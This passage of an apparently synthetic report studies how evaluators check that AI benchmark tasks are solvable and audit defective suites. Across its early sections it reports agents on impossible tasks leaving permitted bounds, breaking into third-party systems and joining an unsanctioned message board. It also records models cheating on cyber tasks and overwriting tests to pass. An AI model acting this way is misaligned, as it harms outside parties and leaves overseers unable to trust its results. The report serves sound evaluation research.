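A prompt like this can distort a score even when the task works. A model that obeys the rules may conclude that it has to stop and score zero on a task it might have solved, while a model that ignores them keeps trying and may succeed. The test then partly measures willingness to break rules and understates the ability of the model that obeys them.

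### Impossible tasks as a hazard

At both OpenAI and AISI, agents given tasks that were or seemed impossible went outside their permitted bounds, and some acted against real people or organisations. An unsolvable task can therefore create a safety risk as well as a measurement error.

During the July incident, OpenAI's agents communicated with one another on an unsanctioned message board. According to OpenAI's figures, the 198 tasks that no model had solved make up 22% of the suite but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. A never-solved task was thus almost 50 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

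This does not prove that impossibility was the cause, because very hard tasks could have the same effect. Agents work on them for longer, and OpenAI found that longer work also made agents more likely to join the board. OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. METR agrees that impossible tasks drive agents to search widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI had asked METR to examine whether the benchmark contributed, and it has some interest in the finding that it did, since a flawed benchmark shifts some of the blame away from OpenAI's model.

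The evidence from AISI is more mixed. Agents took out-of-scope actions in 10 of the 122 runs, and 17 of the 19 actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI sees good reason to believe that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but in some runs the agent broke rules even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. AISI's July analysis also found that every model it tested tried to cheat on cyber tasks some of the time. Fixing the tasks would remove one cause of this behaviour but leave others. AISI has promised to check that its tasks can be solved by the intended route.

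Impossible tasks may do more lasting harm in training, where a model learns from the results. In May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files stored online when the agent had no internet access. In another case, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, which the interface had no way to set. The agent got the result by going outside the interface, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run. It says that faults in its infrastructure and the scale of training make it hard to ensure that every problem is solvable as intended.

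Making a test safer can also change which tasks are solvable. Wang and colleagues let agents install standard software packages while they worked, but the offline version that OpenAI used for Astra after the July incident does not allow this. An earlier solution that relied on installing such a package does not show that the task can be solved offline.

### Tasks made impossible on purpose

Some evaluators want impossible tasks because they show how a model behaves when it has no permitted way to succeed. Anthropic added one to its pre-release tests after finding four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cyber evaluations. The new task is a deliberately misconfigured capture-the-flag challenge whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. Anthropic had never tested models on a cyber exercise that both lacked an intended solution in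 scope and contained conflicting cues about whether it was real.

In this simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

The best result on an unsolvable task is for the model to stop and report that it can't proceed. The grader must count this as a success, but it should not count towards any capability score. τ-bench combined impossible and ordinary tasks in one score, which is partly why empty responses scored so well on it. The model also needs a way to stop. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.

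Evaluators must also be sure that the task is impossible within the rules. Otherwise they might penalise a model for continuing to work on a problem that has a legitimate solution. ExploitGym's 198 never-solved tasks are a poor substitute for a purpose-built test of conduct, because an agent that spends days on one may be wasting its time or may be close to the first working exploit.

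## Reference solutions and expert baselines

The most direct way to show that a task is solvable is to solve it. Evaluators can run a reference solution in the task's own environment or collect an expert baseline, which is the measured result of skilled people attempting the same task under stated conditions. The person who wrote the task usually supplies the reference solution. The experts are seeing the task for the first time, so their attempts also test the instructions.

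### Running a reference solution

A written answer becomes evidence of solvability in four steps:

1. The author writes the solution in a form that a computer can execute, usually a script.
2. The evaluator runs it in a fresh copy of the environment that the model will get, with the same files, packages and network restrictions.
3. The grader that will mark the model accepts the result.
4. The evaluator repeats the run after every change to the instructions, environment or grader.

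*FACET* (2026), which describes a way of generating command-line tasks, adds a control to catch graders that pass everything. The grader first runs in a clean container (an isolated copy of the environment) where nobody has attempted the task, and it must give a score of 0. The solution then runs in a second clean container and must score 1. If either check fails, the system classes the fault as a defect in the instructions, environment, solution or grader, makes a repair and repeats the whole procedure, for at most five rounds. *SkillsBench* (2026) likewise admits a task only if its reference solution passes every test.

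Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *TerminalWorld* that most candidate tasks failed this kind of checking. They collected and filtered recordings of command-line sessions that developers had posted online, which left 9,492. An AI model turned each recording into an instruction and a solution script. An AI agent then tried to rebuild the software environment that each script needed, and succeeded for 5,035. The agent also wrote tests for each task and ran three kinds of trial. The full solution had to pass every test, an untouched environment had to fail every test, and shortened versions of the solution had to fail at least one. In the end, 1,530 tasks passed, or 16% of the 9,492 scripts.

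The other 84% may still have been solvable. Some dropped out because the automatic repairs exceeded their budget, and others may have had tests that accepted incomplete work. But the scripts came from sessions on developers' own machines, so past success elsewhere is weak evidence that a solution works in the test.

A program can find the solution to some tasks. *Anchor* (2026) uses tasks set in Odoo, a business management package. A solver finds a plan and certifies that it is feasible, and a script then carries it out in Odoo. The grader used for the AI agents also marks this run and a run in which nothing happens. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* calls for an automatic solver that can complete every challenge in a suite. Such a solver suits planning problems with precise constraints, but the recommendation is harder to follow for cyberattacks, where a program that could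 solve every challenge would itself be a dangerous tool.

A solution written as a script is easy to rerun. Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench, includes an "oracle" agent that copies the solution into the environment at the start of a run and executes it. One command does this for the whole suite, and Harbor's documentation gives that command as the way to check that an installation works. Some solutions stop working or never worked, as with the 14 that failed in Terminal-Bench.

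Suites also change more than users might expect. In January, METR (2026) revised the suite behind its time-horizon estimates, removing 15 of the 170 tasks and changing the definitions of 40 others, usually because of confusing descriptions, loopholes or scoring errors. After such a change, an earlier solution is not proof that the new version of a task can be solved until someone runs it again.

### What an accepted solution leaves open

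A reference solution that passes the grader proves that some sequence of actions works in the environment. A model still has to find such a sequence from the information it gets.

A scripted reference solution doesn't use the task's instructions, so it passes even if the prompt omits a required file name or contains a misleading rule. A script would have passed in the UK institute's cyber range despite the misleading prompt. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a milder fault in its own CVE-Bench prompts by searching its evaluation logs for cheating. The prompts prohibited models from looking up "any additional information" about a vulnerability. A model that followed this rule could not have downloaded the target's source code, which CAISI considered a reasonable method. CAISI has since rewritten the rule.

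People can catch some of these faults by comparing a task's instructions, solution and tests. For a "Verified" subset of 200 TerminalWorld tasks, four reviewers ran each solution step by step and checked that the instructions stated every condition the tests enforced. Reviewers who know the solution may still overlook a gap that would stop someone new to the task.

A reference solution also shows little about the budget needed to find it. A script that runs in seconds may take days to work out. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, is an extreme case. A model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and its version must produce exactly the same output. The original program proves that a passing program exists, and Epoch AI says that the models get enough information for the task to be fair. The best attempts at one target, a bioinformatics toolkit called gotree,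 passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one on an obscure command for date annotations. Epoch AI considers this near-perfect but accepts that it is not strictly a solution. The original program passes that test too, but this doesn't show whether a model could have worked out the behaviour from the material provided.

A grader may also accept the reference solution but reject other correct ones. Models often take a different route from the reference solution. Chu and colleagues compared the commands that agents used in successful attempts with those in the reference solutions and found a median overlap of 21.4%. In one task, the solver had to extract login details from a recording of network traffic. The reference solution used a program called ettercap, while agents used tshark and Python. The grader accepted both because it checked only the result. If it had looked for traces of ettercap,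 it would have passed the reference solution and wrongly failed the agents. An evaluator can check for this fault by running a second solution that takes a different route.

Finally, the software that connects a model to the task can fail even when the task is sound. Of the 200 Verified tasks, 21 had an infrastructure error for at least one of the eight models that Chu and colleagues compared. Errors were more common with an agent program called OpenHands, whose pass rate was 45.0% if errors counted as failures and 57.3% if they were excluded. The difference implies that about 43 of the 200 tasks broke down before the agent could start. Running the reference solution through Harbor's oracle agent would not reveal these failures, because the oracle agent does not use OpenHands.

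### Designing an expert baseline

The value of an expert baseline depends on who took part and under what conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, calls for details of the number of participants, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. Under the standard, a developer without a human baseline should explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement.

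METR has one of the better documented baselining programmes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR's own staff made 249 on tasks that take only seconds, and contractors made the other 558 on longer tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people who made the attempts, called baseliners, had about five years of relevant experience on average.

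On most of the longer tasks, the contractors worked in the same environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other contractors. The contractors succeeded in 286 of the 558 attempts, or 51%.

One of the paper's authors put the cost of baselining at more than $150,000 in a reply to the online post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. That is about $60 per hour of human work. The total excludes infrastructure and payments to task writers.

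Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, ran a smaller programme for a biology test that major AI developers use. It has three tasks:

- In Fragment Design, the solver designs short pieces of DNA that will join up into a longer sequence.
- In Screening Evasion, the solver disguises the pieces so that they pass the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.
- In Liquid Handling Robot, the solver writes code for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA.

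The baseliners had a PhD in a field such as molecular biology, or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task and received $200 for each one they finished. Liu and colleagues banned AI assistance and enforced the ban by taking screenshots and comparing submissions with AI-written answers. Between nine and 13 people attempted each task. The baseliners spent 175 hours in total, and their fees must have come to roughly $7,000.

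Benchmark developers may not run a human baseline study even when it would be cheaper. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) presents 110 tasks in which web agents gather information and organise it into documents, but it reports no controlled human baseline. It estimates that one human attempt at each task would take about three hours, which comes to $4,950 for the whole set at $15 an hour.

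Developers can save money by having experts attempt only a sample of the tasks. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of professional work in areas such as consulting, banking and law, experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks carried out 96 of them from scratch, a fifth of the suite. This was partly to check that people could complete them. It revealed minor problems in 10% of the sampled tasks, and the developers applied the fixes to the rest of the suite. The experts took 1.37 hours per task on average, so the check required about 130 hours of work.

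If people complete all 96 tasks in a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of unsolvable tasks in the suite is about 3%. This is good evidence about the average task but less useful for a rule-out claim, because unsolvable tasks tend to be among the hardest. A developer making such a claim would do better to sample the hardest tasks more heavily or test all of them.

### Equal conditions and blinding

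An expert's success shows that a task is solvable for a model only if the model has what the expert had. METR therefore generally gives people and agents the same instructions and lets them take the same actions, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Giving experts the same tools as the model can still put them at a disadvantage. All three ABC-Bench tasks require code, but a biologist designing DNA fragments would normally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand. Liu and colleagues think this may have lowered the experts' scores, and they recommend letting people use their usual tools. That would measure experts' abilities more fairly, but a success with a web tool that the model lacks would not show that the task is solvable in the model's environment. An evaluator can get both kinds of evidence, along with a reference solution from someone other than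 the task's author, by having the expert find the answer with familiar tools and then carry it out in the model's environment.

Baseliners also need to attempt the task without knowing the solution, since otherwise they test only the environment and the grader. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose research experiments, recruited 24 researchers with experience directly related to their tasks. Beforehand, they saw only a high-level summary of the problem. Each was also paid for 4–16 hours of background reading, which helped make up for a model's broad knowledge without revealing the answer. At least two people then attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the systems under test.

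*TasteVal* uses the best human attempt on each task as its baseline. This is the right choice for showing that a task can be solved, because one success is enough to prove it. An evaluator setting a capability threshold may care more about what a typical expert achieves.

METR reports that people completed every task in its original suite at least once. Many of these runs were done by METR staff or under looser conditions, so Kwa and colleagues left them out of the baseline figures. The excluded runs are still good evidence that the environments and graders worked, but weaker evidence that the instructions were sufficient, because staff may know things the instructions leave out.

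### When experts fail

Contractors failed in about half of their attempts at METR's longer tasks, even though METR says all the tasks were possible. Kwa and colleagues attribute many of these failures to causes that don't apply to models. Some contractors lacked the expertise for their task, and others may have been bored or interrupted. The payment scheme also rewarded people for giving up early and moving to a task where they expected to earn more. Kwa and colleagues calculated the contractors' time horizon with the method they use for models and got about 1.5 hours, far below the eight hours METR was willing to pay for.

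One expert's failure is therefore weak evidence that a task is impossible. If experts succeed half of the time, two independent attempts will both fail on a quarter of the solvable tasks, and it takes five attempts to bring that share below 5%. At METR's approximate hourly cost, five attempts at an eight-hour task would cost about $2,400. Success rates on the longest tasks were often below half, so those tasks could require more attempts.

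An expert may also fail because they lack context, so a failed baseline may mean only that the evaluator hired the wrong kind of expert. METR asked contractors to fix problems in its own software and compared them with the software's maintainers. On one problem, a maintainer took 20 minutes and produced a fix that METR could use unchanged. A contractor took 113 minutes, and the fix needed changes. Across the set of problems, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

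An average score may not show whether anyone completed the task. In ABC-Bench, the experts' mean scores were 0.33 on Fragment Design, 0.22 on Screening Evasion and 0.20 on Liquid Handling Robot. Because the grader gives partial credit, a mean of 0.20 could mean that one expert got a perfect score and several got zero, or that nobody came close to a perfect score.

The published percentiles help show whether any expert solved a task. On Fragment Design, a perfect score put Claude Opus 4.6 at the 92nd percentile of the 12 experts, which implies that one expert also had a perfect score. On the robot task, a score of 0.73 was higher than every expert's, so no expert completed the task, and the human data alone can't show that it was solvable.

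UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives similar averages for its private question sets. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. These figures are useful for comparing models with experts, but to find out which questions are sound, an evaluator would need to know whether at least one expert answered each one correctly.

### Estimates in place of runs

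Long tasks are the most expensive to baseline, so evaluators often estimate the human time instead of measuring it. After METR's January revision, its suite had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. When no baseline attempt succeeds, the estimate may be the task creator's forecast, as *Think Fast* (2026) describes.

The contributor who wrote the post about METR's paper gives an example of how weak such an estimate can be. None of METR's baseliners completed the contributor's task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester the contributor recruited. The contributor and the playtester both earned more if the playtester reported more hours. The contributor believes the playtester was honest but is uneasy about the incentive. METR's data also list 18 hours for the easy version of the task and only 10 for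 the hard version.

When the contributor removed the tasks with estimated times, the trend in AI progress hardly changed. One suggested explanation is that most of those tasks were so hard that no AI system had solved them. If so, models failed most of the tasks with the least human evidence, and failed tasks are where proof of solvability matters most for interpreting a low score.

Cyber tests have the same gap. UK AISI relies on expert judgement to estimate how long its cyber and software tasks would take a person. Irregular, which supplied the seven "Elite" challenges, describes the difficulty levels of its test suite by who should be able to solve them. For example, the easy challenges are "expected to be solvable" by practitioners with limited experience. This prediction comes from people who know the field and may well be correct, but it doesn't show that a particular challenge can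 be solved, since one with a missing file would keep the same difficulty label.

### Tasks that are too large for one person

Some tasks are so large that a normal baseline is impractical. Epoch AI believes that rebuilding gotree would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. At $60 an hour, one attempt would cost roughly $5,000 to $40,000 and might fail. Claude Opus 4.7 produced a near-perfect version in 14 hours for $251.

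MirrorCode doesn't need human runs to show that its tasks can be solved, because every task starts from a program that already exists. A cyber range has no such program, but its designers can write an attack and run it from start to finish. Evaluators could also give each stage to a different expert, which would reveal a server that never starts or a password that doesn't work. They would still have to run the stages in sequence to show that the whole task is solvable, since one stage may depend on something that an earlier one was supposed to leave behind, and the full attack may exceed the model's budget.

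Models leave many tasks unsolved even with a large budget. A run on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The Decoder reports that the best model scored 56% and that every model failed the most complex tasks. The evidence that those tasks can be solved is still the original program and Epoch AI's judgement that the models have enough information.

### When a model solves the task first

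A model's success can show that a task is solvable when experts have failed it. On ABC-Bench's robot task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored perfectly in all ten runs, so the task was solvable and the experts' low scores reflected their own difficulties with it. Liu and colleagues also tested model-written scripts in a real laboratory, where those by OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled the DNA correctly in all three experiments.

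The published results don't show that anyone can get full marks on Screening Evasion. The best model averaged 0.78, and no expert matched it. Several leading models refused the task, so we can't tell from their results whether they could have solved it.

A model's success proves that a task can be solved only if the model used the intended route. OpenAI's 700 solved ExploitGym tasks are uncertain evidence because the grader checked only the flag, not how the model got it. The model must also have worked under the same conditions as the test, since a task that one model can solve in 19 days may still be impossible under a two-hour limit.

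Models may also solve a task from memory. MirrorCode's targets are open-source programs, so the models have probably seen some of the code in training. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they showed signs of having memorised, but it can't rule out that memory helped. If a model reproduces a memorised program, this shows that the environment and grader work, much as a reference solution does, but not that the task can be completed from the information provided.

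The main weakness of using a model's success to prove that a task can be solved is timing. Suppose a developer says that its model lacks a capability because it failed ten hard tasks. If a stronger model later solves all ten, the developer learns that the earlier failures were meaningful, but by then a model with the capability exists. No model has yet solved the tasks that mark the next capability level, so a developer needs another kind of proof when it makes its decision.

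| Evidence | What it shows | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | The environment allows a solution and the grader accepts it | Gaps in the instructions, the difficulty of finding a solution within the budget, and correct routes that the grader rejects | The author's time, then mostly computing time for each rerun |
| Expert success | A person can complete the task from the instructions | Whether a model with different tools or less time could do so; if every expert fails, solvability remains open | About $60 an hour at METR; $200 per finished task for Liu and colleagues |
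| Model success | A model can complete the task with the tools and budget it had | Tasks that no model has solved; cheating or memorisation can produce a false proof | $251 for gotree; $2,600 for one of the largest MirrorCode tasks |

The methods work best together. A reference solution is cheap enough to require for nearly every task, so evaluators can spend their budget for experts on the hardest tasks and those with complicated instructions. If a blind expert fails where the reference solution passes, the evaluator can show the expert the solution and ask what was missing. The expert may have lacked a skill, in which case the task is measuring what it should, or a fact that the instructions left out.

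### The leakage objection

Test designers have a reason to avoid writing solutions down, because models may train on them. In a February 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem described the trade-off for hacking challenges. Public competitions provide a free human baseline, because hundreds of people may have tried each challenge, but players also post their solutions online. UK AISI can avoid this by commissioning its own challenges, but it then has to organise its own baselines.

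A model can also find a solution during a test. CAISI discovered that it had not told models to avoid looking up Cybench flags or walkthroughs online. It now runs coding tests offline. In cyber tests, it lets models install packages and visit a list of approved sites.

A test designer can still keep a solution privately. CAISI suggests that developers share solutions only on request or protect the files from automated collection. It wants solutions to exist because it uses them to review transcripts. The AI models that do this reviewing became more reliable at spotting shortcuts when CAISI gave them the intended solutions.

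Evaluators already use several such protections. METR stores the solutions to one of its suites in compressed files and asks people to report any uncompressed copies they find online. Epoch AI has published 22 of the 25 MirrorCode programs and holds back the other three as a private test set. Irregular develops most of its challenges in-house. Harbor copies in the solution only when its oracle agent runs, so the file doesn't have to be in the environment while a model attempts the task.

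METR labels the contributor's task "fully private", but the contributor points out that METR could hardly have known if someone had reused the idea elsewhere and posted a solution. A solution could become public this way whether or not METR keeps its own reference solution.

For safety decisions, a leaked solution is usually less dangerous than an unsolvable task. An unsolvable task may lead a developer to leave out safeguards it needs, while a memorised solution may lead it to add unnecessary ones. Leaks do more damage to research on trends, because newer models have had more opportunity to train on the answers.

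In biology and cybersecurity, a reference solution may itself be dangerous, which is a good reason to restrict who can read it. Liu and colleagues withhold even the prompt for Screening Evasion, and a reference solution for an ExploitGym task would be a working exploit for real software. A developer can still disclose that a solution exists, when it last ran and whether the grader accepted it. If ExploitGym's designers wrote exploits and kept them private, models would be unlikely to have memorised them, and the exploits would show which tasks can be solved.

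## Defect audits of task suites

A defect audit is a systematic search of a task suite for defective tasks, with a count of the defects and a reason for each one. Auditors often find defects in suites that their creators had already checked. For example, several rounds of reviewers, including nine subject experts, checked ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, still found 12 defects, all of which the suite's creators confirmed. In one task, the instructions require a list of drugs in SMILES, which represents a molecule as a string of characters, but the grader looks for ordinary drug names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

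Tu and colleagues blame such faults partly on "solution fixation", in which a task's writer has one solution in mind and assumes its details are obvious to everyone.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned their advice on building test suites into a list of yes-or-no items, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its three parts cover task validity, outcome validity and reporting, which includes whether a suite's developers disclose known flaws and estimate their effect on scores. Several task validity items concern whether tasks can be solved. Under these items, developers should verify the reference answers and the setup of each task, supply an automatic solver and investigate outliers in trial runs.

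Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular suites, including Cybench, SWE-bench and OSWorld. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. These are counts of suites, so they don't show what share of tasks was defective.

The flaws caused relative errors of up to 100%. The extreme case appears to be SWE-Lancer, a programming suite in which an agent could overwrite the test files with tests that always pass and score 100% without solving anything. Most of the errors Zhu and colleagues measured also made scores too high. The main exception was a 28-point underestimate in OSWorld. That figure is a better guide than the 100% figure to how far broken tasks can lower a score.

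### Expert review of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI selected the 500 problems in 2024 by having software engineers screen 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers independently reviewing each one.

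By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

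The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems, or 82, which made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable person or model:

- In 49 problems (35.5%), the tests demanded particular details of implementation and rejected other correct solutions. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions.
- In 26 problems (18.8%), the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covers a single bug, but its tests cover three.
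- The other seven (5.1%) had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole suite, because OpenAI audited the problems that were hardest for o3, which tend to have more defects. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Most of those are probably solvable, since o3 solved them consistently, but their tests may be too lenient.

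A faulty task can also go unnoticed when a model solves it from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

If all 82 faulty problems were impossible, the maximum score would be 83.6%, and a model scoring 80.9% would have solved nearly every solvable problem. This calculation is inexact because models can pass some faulty problems from memory, but an evaluator still could not treat the missing 19 points as a measure of what the model was unable to do.

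OpenAI connects SWE-bench Verified to its safety work only in general terms. It says that tracking progress in autonomous software engineering is an important part of its Preparedness Framework, which also covers AI self-improvement. The post does not describe the suite as a test of AI research ability, or name a model that OpenAI placed below a threshold because of its score. There is no evidence here that the suite's defects led to a wrong safety decision.

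OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer suite with longer tasks, and then audited that suite too. In the audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents working with a human researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, and a separate review with five engineers per task found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the suite is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

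Many of these broken tasks can still be passed. The best pass rate was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but if the engineers are right, only 482 tasks are sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. Some tasks have tests that accept an incomplete fix, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated detail. An evaluator who treated every broken task as unsolvable would calculate a score ceiling of 66%, well below the 80.3% a model had already achieved.

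### Using results to decide where to look

Expert review is expensive. Reviewing each of 500 tasks six times would take 3,000 reviews, so auditors often use models' results to choose which tasks to inspect.

The simplest approach is to flag tasks that no model has solved, such as the 198 in ExploitGym. OpenAI's rule for SWE-bench Verified also flagged problems that o3 solved only some of the time. This can catch a task that a model passes only when it happens to guess an unstated requirement. Neither rule can distinguish a broken task from a hard one, and 56 of the 138 problems OpenAI flagged had no material fault.

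Auditors can also look for tasks that weak models pass and strong models fail. One cause is an answer key that contains a common mistake. Weaker models make the same mistake and get credit for it, while stronger ones answer correctly and fail. If exactly five of ten models pass a task and success is unrelated to a model's strength, the chance that those five are the weakest is 1 in 252.

This check needs results from many models, and it cannot flag a task that every model fails. It can also raise a false alarm in dangerous-capability tests, where a stronger model may fail because it refused.

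Results that look too good are also worth checking. During trial runs of CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents always passed one type of attack, in which they had to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The agents could contact the server themselves, and closing this shortcut lowered their success rates by 10%.

### Reading transcripts

A transcript of a failed run can show whether the model lacked the skill, refused the task or ran into a fault. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe how to review transcripts when there are too many to read in full. The team includes staff of the UK institute, CAISI and METR. The paper suggests sampling runs that produced error messages or came close to a limit, and cases where a model failed easy tasks but solved harder ones. Searching for "command not found" may reveal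 a missing tool. An AI model can then read more of the transcripts and identify where an agent departed from the known solution.

In their worked example, they ran 40 Cybench challenges ten times each and got unexpectedly low scores. When they read some of the transcripts, they found that the agent had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but this missed some refusals because models phrase them in many ways.

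*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which transcripts explained a low score. A scoring bug in METR's HCAST suite led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. CORE-Bench underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17% because it accepted too narrow a range of answers. In the airline section of τ-bench, Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had nearly halved the measured rate at which agents passed a task five times out of five. Empty responses could also pass tasks in that section, which inflated scores.

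Some transcripts do not show why a run failed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts 150 failed runs from five suites into agent failures, grader errors, broken tasks and cases with too little evidence to decide. An agent that gives up early may never reach the broken part of a task, and one that declares a task impossible may be wrong, as some were on ExploitGym. Auditors who read only failed runs also miss undeserved passes.

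### Automated reviewers

AI models can now review whole suites cheaply. Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, a tool that compares a task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment and reports any contradictions. Reviewing 50 complex tasks with five models cost less than $15.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such audit, covering 34,285 tasks from 168 suites. It used Claude Opus 4.7 to look for "major" issues, meaning ones that make a task unsolvable, and reported at least one in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics and 42.2% in safety and alignment, the highest of the nine fields. About half of the issues in safety and alignment concerned grading, which is harder to get right when an answer has no single correct form.

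These rates are rough. When people checked 56 of the major findings, 73% were correct as stated and 91% were at least partly correct. The tool also missed 7 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently decided to fix. The safety category includes more than dangerous-capability tests, so the 42.2% rate is a reason to audit those tests but not an estimate of how many of their tasks are broken.

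Wang, Bianchi and colleagues found that giving their review tool transcripts as well as task files increased the number of tasks flagged with major issues by 8.5% on average across eight suites. Only about half of the tasks that the tool flagged as major with transcripts also got that label from the files alone. Changes in the environment were visible only during a run, while ambiguous task data and leaked tests were easier to spot in the files.

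*Veritas* (2026) describes a stricter method for finding faulty graders. The auditors first check that the reference solution gets full marks. An AI model then reads the grader's code and writes an answer that it predicts the grader will misjudge, and a second model tries to refute the claim. The auditors count a defect only if the real grader gives that answer the predicted score. In one suite, 27 of 82 tasks had at least one defect confirmed this way. Across six suites, most confirmed defects made the grader too lenient, though one grader gave zero to standard commands for SLURM, a program that schedules work on computer clusters.

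This method relies on a demonstration instead of a reviewer's opinion, but it provides little evidence about tasks whose reference solutions fail, which are the tasks whose solvability is most in doubt.

### Audits of biology and cyber tasks

BIXBench tests bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data. Independent reviewers had checked its 205 tasks before publication, but when experts later re-examined 50 of them, they revised the question, the answer or both in 17 (34%). Tu and colleagues split these revisions into 24 issues, and BenchGuard's five models together identified 20 of them exactly. Although BIXBench does not test whether a model can help make a weapon, these revisions show that biology questions can keep serious faults after expert review, which is relevant to the private question sets that developers use.

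For cyber tasks, a basic check is whether each one starts. *CyberEvolver* (2026) leaves out eight of the 200 challenges in NYU CTF Bench because they would not start reliably.

CyberGym has had a much deeper audit. Its 1,507 tasks test whether a model can reproduce a known software vulnerability. The model gets the source code and a description of the bug, and must write an input that triggers it. The grader runs that input on the vulnerable and repaired versions of the software, and accepts it if only the vulnerable one crashes.

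Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked every task. An AI model assessed each one twice, and experts settled the 107 cases in which its two assessments disagreed. Reviewers then checked 90 of the remaining tasks without seeing the model's labels, and two labels changed as a result. The audit found inconsistent materials in 338 tasks (22.4%):

- In 205, the repaired version still contains a bug that fits the description. An input that triggers this bug may crash both versions, in which case the grader rejects it.
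- In 110, the description and the software patch concern a different bug from the one in the reference crash report.
- In 14, only the description is misleading.
- In nine, only the patch is wrong. This has no direct effect on the standard test, where neither the model nor the grader uses the patch.

One task concerns rawspeed, a program that decodes photographs. The repair added a missing check for red and blue pixels but not for green ones. GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu AI, produced an input that crashed the vulnerable version in the right place. It received no credit because the input also crashed the repaired version.

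Most of the 338 inconsistent tasks could still be passed, since GLM-5.3 passed 234 of them. Its pass rate was 71.7% on tasks where a matching bug remained in the repaired version and 90.0% on tasks with no known inconsistency. The two groups may differ in difficulty, and Ding and Wu did not repair the tasks and run the model again, so the gap does not measure how much the defects lowered its pass rate.

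The audit also found that in 89 of GLM-5.3's 1,286 passes, the input appeared to trigger a different bug from the one specified. Another ten passes lacked enough evidence to tell. Only 20 of the inputs rejected for crashing both versions appeared to trigger the right bug. Counting only passes confirmed to trigger the right bug lowers the pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%. Ding and Wu relied on crash signatures and an AI model for nearly all of these judgements, and nobody has independently validated them. If they are roughly right, CyberGym overstates GLM-5.3's success at reproducing the specified bugs, despite the benchmark's many inconsistent tasks.

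### Repairing a suite and running it again

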